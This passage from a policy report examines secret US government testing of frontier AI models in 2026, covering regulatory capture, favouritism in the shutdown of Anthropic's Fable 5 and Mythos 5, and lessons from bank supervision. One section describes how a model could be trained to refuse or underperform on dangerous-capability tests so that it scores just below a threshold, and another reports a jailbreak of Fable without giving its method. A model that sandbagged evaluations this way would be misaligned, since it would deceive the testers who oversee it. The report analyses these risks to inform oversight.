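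Developers and agencies also share staff. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a June 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model. Under Kwak's idea of cultural capture, NSA staff would come to see the engineers as part of their own group. But the engineers reportedly help the agency use the model, not judge it, so their influence would have to pass from the NSA staff they work with to the staff who judge the model.

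The fear of losing access is the most awkward channel because it works on honest people. Testers need developers to hand over unreleased models, and the order lets developers refuse. Suppose a tester thinks a model's release should be delayed by two months but expects the developer to stop cooperating if that happens. The tester may decide that seeing the next five models matters more than being strict about this one. That could be the right decision, but if testers make it often enough, the developer ends up with a lenient regulator without offering anyone anything.

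Government access to a frontier model can depend heavily on the developer's choice. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and organisations but not to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Axios's *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and it was unclear whether turmoil inside the agency had contributed to its lack of access. The order later made CISA one of the three bodies in charge of the testing scheme.

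Developers depend on the government too. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer that wants federal contracts or hopes to avoid export controls would hesitate to refuse a test. Which side has more to lose probably varies by company.

Even with full access, an agency may rely on the industry to interpret what it finds. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's better information all make capture more likely. Policymakers who know they lack expertise seek out experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The article presents this as a danger of any AI regulation, and publishing test results would only partly address it.

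### Evidence from studies of AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asked experts directly about capture. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which ones currently mattered in AI. These came up most often:

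| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

"Managing information" is the channel closest to this report's question. It covers withholding facts and releasing flattering ones, and one interviewee cited OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up as important, so they don't measure how much any channel changed a policy. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention the items on it.

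Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. This view is some evidence against the complaint about large incumbents, but the interviewee spoke more than two years before the government wrote a framework that only some companies could read.

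Most of the experts also doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. This fits the last row of the invented example, in which everyone can see the favour but granting it does the official little harm. Wei and colleagues still recommended more transparency, along with more technical expertise in government and independent funding for researchers.

The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before the government had signed its first testing agreements with developers. They are evidence of what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but not of how secret testing works in practice.

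Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool that researchers had selected for relevance to the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories sampled from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025.

Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. Anyone who collects examples of capture will tend to find a lot of it. The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35.

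The list is also broad enough to include companies that break existing laws or exaggerate what their technology can do. Neither would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition unless a regulator's decisions also shifted. Birhane and colleagues wrote that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The news stories they counted predate the order by more than a year, and such a count would miss most of what happens in a classified test.

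Nobody has shown that developers have captured the secret American testing process. Critics infer the risk from the officials' incentives, from what happened in other industries and from who took part. The Cato Institute (2026), which objects to the secrecy, wrote that it leaves room for speculation that a company won approval through cronyism or that evaluators ignored problems, and that the same doubts arise when officials hold a model back.

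The best documented case of influence concerns the rules. An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review period, and the final version shortened it after AI companies pushed back, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is still a single decision, and someone would have to argue that the longer review served the public better. Trump also stated his own reason for caution, that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. Officials have also made decisions that developers presumably disliked, such as restricting who could use GPT-5.6 Sol.

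Secrecy makes it hard to investigate further, because outsiders have neither the threshold nor the scores to compare with the decisions. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outsiders also can't see which companies shaped the framework. Comparing the red-lined draft with the seven-page final text would show what the companies asked for and how much of it they got.

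## The case that confidentiality is necessary and can protect regulators

Supporters of confidential testing argue that it keeps dangerous information from attackers and encourages developers to cooperate. Some economic theory also suggests that publicity can make a regulator more lenient. American officials have said little in defense of confidentiality. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmarking process but doesn't explain why it should be classified. The closest it comes to a reason is a general policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries".

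The White House didn't respond when asked why it was keeping the framework private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported two unattributed defences: that national security required it, and that the document was still evolving. A columnist in Semafor similarly argued that the government wasn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". But by then the White House had said the framework was complete, and an agency can publish a document it expects to revise.

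Officials said no more about the halt to CAISI's reports. According to Gizmodo's summary of The Wall Street Journal's story, the halt came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the halt. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have contributed.

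Cairncross gave a broader rationale at a cybersecurity conference, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (CyberScoop). He was talking about AI policy in general, but the same reasoning extends to test results. If defenders need months to fix a flaw, they benefit when nobody publicises it in the meantime.

Some people accept classified tests but want less secrecy around them. In his June letter, Senator Ted Budd backed the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

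### Keeping weaknesses from attackers

Suppose testers find that a model can break into a common type of hospital network by combining two unpatched flaws. If they publish the method, attackers will know what to try. Publishing only the result can also help attackers. If they read that a model had beaten a particular real system, they would know the system was worth attacking. This is a reasonable objection to Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified government systems. AISI's simulated networks largely avoid this problem because they don't belong to anybody.

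Detailed hacking benchmarks could also show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A hostile group that trains its own hacking model needs a way to measure progress, and a good government test would save it from having to build one. A foreign intelligence service might even use scores for unreleased models to choose which one to steal.

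These are strong reasons to hide test tasks, tools and unpatched flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide how many models the agencies reviewed, how long the reviews took or how often officials asked for a delay, because that information wouldn't help anyone break into a network. Anthropic itself announced that it was holding back its latest model to strengthen protections against hacking, even though news of a delay might make a model look dangerous.

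A specific flaw becomes less dangerous once defenders have fixed it. A tester can also publish results while protecting its methods. AISI publishes scores for named models, and in October 2026 it announced that it had tightened security around its evaluations but still had work to do.

### Training for the test

A developer that has the test questions can train its model on them. In most fields the worry is that this will raise the score, but a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings scrutiny, so a developer might want a low one. It could train the model to refuse the published tasks or do them badly while leaving it able to do similar ones. If it also knew the threshold, it could submit a version that scored just below it and improve the model later.

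Hidden tests may stay useful for longer than public ones because secrecy can stop developers from training on the answers. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". A test is saturated when the leading models do so well that it hardly distinguishes between them. Secrecy can't prevent this when the models have simply improved.

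The risk of gaming is a good reason to hide current tasks from everyone, including developers, but it does little to justify the American arrangement, in which agencies can share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but don't have to show them to Congress. Legislators don't train frontier models, so a committee with security clearance could see the threshold without helping anyone game it. The risk of gaming also ends when an agency retires a test, although the tasks might still be useful to attackers.

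### Candour between developers and officials

Developers take part in the American scheme voluntarily, and they will probably share less if they expect the press to report their failed safety tests. The order tries to reassure them with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Bank supervisors use a similar argument for keeping their examinations private.

When outside evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", an interviewee said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The interviewee attributed short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. A tester who promises confidentiality may get more time and a more complete version of the model.

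British experience only partly supports the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic may now be withholding new models from AISI, and Kelly reported that Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model. But publication is only one possible reason, and AISI had already tested both companies' models and published the results. Too much secrecy can also discourage cooperation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the White House briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

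Officials also need to be candid with each other. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect "public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor" out of concern for appearances. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, quotes this passage and notes that more than 30 countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, for instance, withholds working papers until the government has carried out the decision. But this argument only supports keeping the discussion secret, usually for a limited time, and doesn't extend to the final decision.

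If a tester softens a finding to keep a developer's cooperation, the confidentiality that secured the tester's access also hides the change.

### Agencies with their own mission and money

A small testing centre may need industry support to defend its budget, but the NSA doesn't. The NSA also has its own reason to worry about AI models that can hack, since it protects classified government networks. AISI has argued that state-backed testers have distinctive expertise in assessing national security risks, which would make them less reliant on developers to interpret the results. These factors should lower k, the share of a firm's stake that it can turn into benefits for an official. In the invented example in the previous section, reducing k from 0.02 to 0.005 was enough for the official to resist the firm's influence even when outsiders could see little.

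The government has been willing to displease developers. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June 2026 the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before making them available. A captured government would be unlikely to do that. However, Forlini doesn't say which agency made the decision, and the decision came before the evaluation framework was finished.

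The NSA is financially independent of developers but could still hesitate to upset them, because it depends on what they choose to show it and uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview in its own work. The America First Policy Institute, which approves of the order's aims, warned that the most capable models are undisclosed ones that only the companies' own staff can use, and called this a loophole in government testing.

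### How the threat of criticism makes officials lenient

Firms can use publicity against their regulators. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants peers or future employers to think she is competent. She oversees an electricity company whose costs are either low or high, and only the company knows which. She should be tough on prices if costs are low and generous if they are high. She gets a signal about the costs, which is more reliable if she is competent.

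The company announces in advance that it will complain publicly, with proof, if the regulator is tough when its costs are high, and will otherwise stay silent. A mistakenly tough decision will therefore damage her reputation, while a mistakenly generous one will stay hidden. An able regulator follows her signal about the company's costs because it is usually right. A less able one sometimes follows her signal and sometimes plays safe by being generous regardless. If she always played safe, toughness would prove ability, and she would be tempted to try it. Regulators are therefore too generous overall, and this bias grows as they care more about their reputations relative to doing the job well.

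Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. If commissioners fear criticism, those with longer terms should worry less about their next job and so review prices more often when a company's costs fall. If they take bribes, longer terms should have the opposite effect, because commissioners with longer terms are cheaper to bribe in the model.

The results fit the fear-of-criticism explanation better. In the 2007 working paper, Leaver estimated that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest, but had no effect when they were at their highest. Each extra year of term length was also associated with household prices that were about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver valued this at around $20 a year for the average household, which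 assumes it uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10,000, which is closer to typical American use, the saving would be about $7.

This is evidence against bribery in those commissions, but it doesn't rule out capture in the broader sense. A company that repeatedly gets lenient decisions by threatening to embarrass its regulator might well meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. Leaver compared longer and shorter terms rather than secret and open agencies, so the study doesn't show how much secrecy would help.

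If Leaver's model applies to AI testing, officials might let a worrying AI model through because they fear that the developer will accuse them of delaying a harmless product. Secrecy would remove this fear only if it silenced the developer too, and in June OpenAI was free to tell the public that it was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. Outsiders, meanwhile, have no scores they could use to criticise officials for being too lenient. This is close to the one-sided criticism that causes the problem in Leaver's model. The government could correct the imbalance by stopping developers from complaining or by letting outsiders see when officials have wrongly let a model through.

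### How being watched makes experts conform

Prat found a different problem with publicity, which arises even when no firm is trying to influence anyone. In the model, an expert wants to appear competent. Prat distinguishes between showing the public the expert's decision and showing it the outcome.

Prat's numerical example can be restated in terms of AI testing. Half of all models are dangerous and half of all testers are skilled, but nobody, including the testers, knows which testers are skilled. A skilled tester always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. An unskilled tester always guesses. Suppose at first that testers report what they find, and that the public later learns whether each model was dangerous. The table shows the probability the public would then assign to a tester being skilled.

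| | Model was dangerous | Model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester called it dangerous** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Tester called it safe** | 0 | 1/2 |

When the public sees each tester's call, a tester never looks worse for calling a model dangerous than for calling it safe, and sometimes looks much better. Testers whose evidence points to safety are therefore tempted to report danger anyway. All testers end up making the same call whatever they find, and they are right only half the time. If the public sees only whether each call was right, testers do best by following their evidence. They are then right five times out of eight, and the public also learns something about who is skilled.

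Here publicity makes testers too alarmist. That may be realistic, since finding a hidden hacking ability takes skill, whereas anyone can fail to find one. Testers would instead be too lenient if they wanted to impress people who thought alarm was naive, such as a developer that might hire them. Prat's result also doesn't always hold. Showing the public an expert's decisions does harm only when one finding is much better evidence of the expert's ability than the other. Otherwise it helps the public judge the expert.

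Prat's argument also depends on the public seeing the consequences of decisions. The American scheme hides decisions and, often, the evidence that might show they were wrong. If officials miss a dangerous ability and a criminal uses it months later, outsiders may never connect the two. Prat concluded that experts' decisions should generally stay private until the public can see how they turned out, when it can safely see more of them. For AI testing, this supports publishing a review some time after a model's release rather than permanent secrecy. A review helps less when officials hold a model back, because nobody learns what it would have done.

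### What publicity does to the firm's stake

In the previous section's calculation, an official softens a finding if k × D is greater than p × L. The critics' example changed only p, the chance that an outsider discovers the favour. If publicity also raises D, the developer's loss from an adverse finding, the developer will spend more to prevent one.

The table keeps k at 0.02 and L, the official's loss if exposed, at $6 million. The figures are again invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

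| Case | D | p | k × D | p × L | The official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public findings that don't affect sales | 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Holds firm |
| Public findings that do affect sales | 150 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Gives way |
| Secret findings that few people can check | 100 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | Gives way |
| Secret findings that cleared overseers check | 100 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 2.1 | Holds firm |

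In the second row, the official gives way even with publicity, because D exceeds $120 million, the point at which the two sides are equal. This shows that publicity can fail, but not that secrecy would work better. The official also gives way when few people can check, and the expected penalty is then much smaller.

Supporters of confidentiality need something like the last row, where the public sees nothing, but cleared overseers make discovery of a favour nearly as likely as publicity would. Publicity then adds little to p and may add a lot to D. In general, publicity increases the temptation relative to the expected penalty only if D rises by a larger proportion than p. From the third row to the second, p quadruples while D rises by half, so publicity still helps on balance. From the fourth row to the second, p rises by only a seventh, and publicity does harm.

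The American scheme looks more like the third row, since the order requires no reports to Congress on individual models. D may also hardly rise, because some customers might see an official warning about a model's hacking ability as proof that the model is powerful.

To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare what developers lose in sales, contracts or share price after a public adverse finding with what they lose after a private one. They would also need to know how often overseers catch softened findings under each system. A second team could estimate this by retesting a random sample of models without knowing the original results, then counting how many of the softened findings the usual overseers had caught.

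A better experiment would decide at random which reviews to publish, tell the testers beforehand, and use the second team to see which group's findings were softer. CAISI's halt allows a cruder comparison, in which someone with clearance could check whether its internal findings after June 2026 became more or less severe than a retest would justify. But the centre also lost its director and started testing newer models in those months, so any change might be unrelated to publication.

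## The case that government favouritism is the larger danger

Some critics worry more about officials pressuring developers than about developers influencing officials. They argue that an administration that reviews AI models in secret can reward companies it likes and punish those it doesn't, and describe both as security decisions. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, have each made a version of this argument. Most of their evidence comes from June and July 2026, when the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to restrict one of its own.

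### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and has strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

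In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials gave no specific details in the letter and described their evidence only verbally. The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one in Fable, and PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials on the day of the directive.

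Accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

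Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but someone with the Amazon report could easily repeat the test. CAISI examined Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, the public had to rely on the account of the company with the most to gain.

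In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said the official explanation also kept changing. Officials first complained that they couldn't get Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the phone. They then cited the jailbreak, and some days later a Mythos customer with supposed links to China. Ball identified the customer as SK Telecom, a South Korean company, and said that weeks earlier Anthropic had announced the expansion that included it.

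The Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The day after the directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that expelling the company from his department had been "the right move", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The Brennan Center reports that allies of the administration denied the dispute had contributed to the directive.

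### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Less than two weeks after the shutdown, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

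The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the process was voluntary in its case but, according to Cybersecurity Dive, also said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

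Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. De Mooy (2026) was probably criticising this list in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* when she wrote that roughly 100 organisations had access but nobody had published the eligibility criteria. The earliest of the withheld government messages about cleared customers dates from 25 June, the day before both lists took effect.

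In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use future frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices through their own partner programmes, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official again denied that the government approves releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that a place on the whitelist might be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

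A bank with early access to a powerful hacking model can find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals get a similar tool, while a rival bank without access has to wait. Favouritism in choosing partners could therefore distort competition in industries that don't make AI.

### What the critics argue

*Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), written for Cato the day after the shutdown, argued that people should be able to know in advance the rules that apply to them. The public had learned of the directive from Anthropic, not the government, and hardly anyone had expected officials to use export controls this way. Frazier also argued that like cases should be treated alike, so if hacking ability was the reason for the directive, other developers with similar models should have been getting letters too.

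OpenAI also faced a restriction two weeks later, which partly counters Frazier's argument. But OpenAI received a request before launch and could still serve some customers, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after launch and had to cut everyone off.

Juan Londoño, also at Cato, called the process a "licensing system in disguise". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that it was worse in some ways than drug approval, where officials must decide on technical grounds and companies can appeal. He concluded that companies that avoid the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic said it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Any retaliation was probably for something else. Londoño lists regulatory capture and politicisation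 together as likely results of government vetting, so he doesn't claim that favouritism is the larger danger.

Ball, who had been the main drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, when he first criticised the executive order. He discussed the Fable ban about a week after it began, in the same interview where he explained his decision to join OpenAI. By 23 July he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). His criticism of the ban is more credible because it defended a competitor of his future employer. His later complaints about the restrictions on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, deserve more caution.

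Ball blamed the ban on genuine security concerns, officials' poor understanding of frontier AI and the politics around Anthropic. He said he probably wouldn't know how much each contributed even if he still worked in the White House. He worried more broadly that a small group would make secret decisions about models the public had never heard of, and he said he would object to this under any president.

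The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay apparently by Ball, argues that the order had created a licensing regime in practice, and that even the administration didn't seem to know what the regime required. If so, publishing the criteria couldn't have solved the problem in June, because officials would have had to write them first.

### Profiting from a threat

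In Stigler's theory, an industry seeks favours from the state. The law and economics scholar Fred McChesney added in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that politicians can threaten an industry with a costly rule and then accept payment for dropping it. One of his examples was a federal rule on what used-car dealers had to tell buyers about defects. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to work on such a rule, then vetoed it in 1982 after dealers lobbied members of Congress and donated to them.

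McChesney called this rent extraction. It differs from capture because the pressure starts with the official, and the firm pays only to keep what it already has. It is also hard to detect, because when the threat works, the costly rule never takes effect.

A firm should be willing to give up as much as q × H, where q is the chance that officials carry out the threat and H is the firm's loss if they do. H can be very large for AI developers. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that they recoup much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

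Vague rules help an official who wants concessions from a developer. In a hypothetical case, a three-week restriction would cost a developer $300 million. If the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this, it should be willing to make concessions worth up to $60 million to remove the risk. If published rules reduced the chance to 2 per cent, it should offer at most $6 million.

Secrecy can also reduce what officials gain from the threat, because a firm will offer less if it can't trust them to leave it alone afterwards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it kept the power to withdraw access to Anthropic's models. A firm in that position might prefer repeated shows of loyalty to one large concession.

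When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some models, staff to work alongside its testers, a "significant compute allocation" and teams for shared government priorities. Bove suggested that Anthropic had reasons beyond its federal contracts to appease the administration, because open hostility could have hindered its plans to go public.

However, honest testers would want most of the same things, and Anthropic said some of the commitments continued work it was already doing. A donation or an end to Anthropic's limits on military use would be better evidence of extraction, because neither would make Fable safer. But Ball cited reports that the NSA had respected the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

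### When favouritism becomes capture

A firm that gives in to a threat from officials hasn't captured them, but favouritism can lead to capture. If a firm's loyalty earns it quick reviews while less friendly rivals wait for months, it has a reason to keep supporting the officials and to encourage them to be strict with its rivals. If it does so, and this repeatedly shifts their decisions away from the public interest, the arrangement meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, even though the officials started it.

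Developers do have ways to influence the administration. In May, the White House called off the signing of an earlier version of the order about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attributed this to a few last-minute calls. The Brennan Center relayed reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to wait. It also noted that some developers had donated large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

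The Fable shutdown also followed a complaint from another company, Amazon. But Amazon is unlikely to have been trying to sabotage Anthropic as a rival, because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and so lost access to a product when Fable went offline.

### Telling the explanations apart

Favouritism, capture and honest security judgement should produce different patterns of decisions. The table shows what an investigator would look for.

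| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest security judgement | Models that pose similar risks get similar treatment, and restrictions end once developers fix the problem | Scores, thresholds and the findings behind each restriction |
| Capture | Officials repeatedly clear models that exceed the threshold after developers press them to | The same, plus records of developers' contacts with officials |
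| Favouritism | Companies in dispute with the administration face longer restrictions than others whose models pose similar risks, or win relief through concessions that don't reduce risk | The same, plus the terms of any concessions |

Outsiders can't carry out any of these tests without the scores and thresholds. They know that the public lost Fable for nineteen days and waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6 after its preview began. Anthropic's worse treatment is consistent with favouritism, but also with honest judgement, because researchers had found a specific jailbreak in Fable, which was already in wide use, while GPT-5.6 hadn't launched. Even capture is possible, since both companies negotiated with officials and had their models on the market within three weeks.

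Opening the records might not settle the matter. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an investigator would have few similar cases to compare, and officials can have several motives at once. The investigator could remove the developer's name from the written findings and ask a second group of cleared experts what they would have done. If the experts kept recommending milder treatment than officials had given to companies that had quarrelled with the administration, this would suggest favouritism. This test would work only if the findings themselves were honest.

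Officials can also favour companies openly. The Fable shutdown was public knowledge within hours, and other developers could take it as a warning. But the evidence that would have shown whether Anthropic deserved the shutdown remained secret.

### Voluntary rules and necessary discretion

Defenders of the order can reply that officials have little power to coerce anyone under a voluntary framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that by ruling out mandatory licensing, the order "slams the door" on an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create new penalties without a basis in existing law. The events of June are also weak evidence of how officials behave under the framework, because they happened before it was finished.

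But the government shut down Fable under export control law, without needing the framework. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider every power the government might use against it, including the government's power as a customer. Courts may limit some of these powers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented and reported that it raised legal questions. But a lawsuit can take longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a developer may give in even if it expects to win.

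Some discretion is also unavoidable. IAPS expects advancing capabilities to keep challenging the policies designed to manage them, and a sensible threshold may become useless within months. Officials who learn that a widely used model has a dangerous jailbreak can't wait for a new rule. They may reasonably restrict the model before investigating, even at the risk of overreacting.

This justifies acting quickly, but not withholding the reasons indefinitely. By 30 June, Anthropic said it could block the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. If that was right, officials could have explained their decision by then without giving attackers much help.

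## Do confidential supervisors go easier on banks?

Bank supervision is probably the closest parallel to secret AI testing. Government examiners review a private firm's internal documents, judge how risky the firm is and tell it what to fix, and the public seldom learns what they found. Examiners have done this at thousands of banks for decades, so economists can measure how examiners behave. In 1989, Congress required regulators to publish one part of the process, so economists can compare the same agencies before and after the change.

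### What supervisors keep secret

American examiners give each bank an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, along with separate grades for its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. A poor grade can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from buying other banks. Examiners can also send a bank a "matter requiring attention", a private notice that lists what it must fix. If the bank doesn't comply, they can impose a public enforcement order, a fine or a limit on its growth, as Hirtle and Kovner (2020) explain in *Bank Supervision*.

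The grades and notices are "confidential supervisory information". Under the Federal Reserve's rules, this information belongs to the Fed, so a bank may not publish even a good grade. The Freedom of Information Act separately exempts bank examination records. In court, regulators can claim the bank examination privilege, which protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts. A judge can override the privilege for good cause. In a 1992 case, the federal appeals court in Washington justified the privilege on the grounds that supervision works only if bankers answer questions openly and examiners state their concerns frankly.

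Banks' second argument is that bad news can cause a run. If depositors hear that examiners have downgraded a bank, they may withdraw their money, and a bank that was only weak may fail.

### What happened when enforcement orders became public

Regulators have been able to issue formal enforcement orders to banks since 1966, but for more than twenty years they generally didn't publish them. After Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, failed in 1984, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed publishing its orders so that depositors could watch their banks more closely. Only 57 of the 768 letters it received supported the idea. Banks warned of runs, and the proposal stalled. In August 1989, Congress responded to a wave of failures among savings and loans, which are mortgage lenders, by passing a law known as FIRREA that required regulators to publish their orders.

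Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, used this change to test whether publicity affects regulators. They made several freedom of information requests for the orders from the secret period, but these failed. However, the new law also made regulators announce when they ended an order, including orders from before 1989, and these notices named the bank and gave the order's original date. They used the notices to reconstruct part of the secret record from 1985 onwards, and compared it with the public orders up to 1997. Their sample had 1,105 banks that received an order and 920 banks of similar size in the same counties that didn't.

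They estimated that a bank was five times as likely to receive its first order in a given quarter after the law as before it, after accounting for its size, capital, bad loans, profits and liquidity. Regulators also stepped in earlier, when a bank's capital had fallen less and it had fewer bad loans.

Publicity also seems to have changed which banks regulators chose. For each measure, the table compares a bank at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. A figure of 1 means both were equally likely to receive an order.

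| Measure | Orders secret | Orders public |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital ratio | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Return on assets | About 1 | 0.76 |

While orders were secret, a bank's capital hardly affected its chance of receiving one, even though capital protects depositors from losses. Once orders were public, a well-capitalised bank was about half as likely to receive one as a poorly capitalised bank. All three measures come from accounts that banks publish, so regulators were acting more on problems that outsiders could also see.

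A regulator who has to act on published numbers has less room to go easy on a friend. But examiners are there partly to find what the accounts don't show, such as poor management, and they may neglect this work if they get no credit for it. Kleymenova and Tomy took this possibility seriously, and it resembles Prat's worry that experts who are being watched will do what looks competent.

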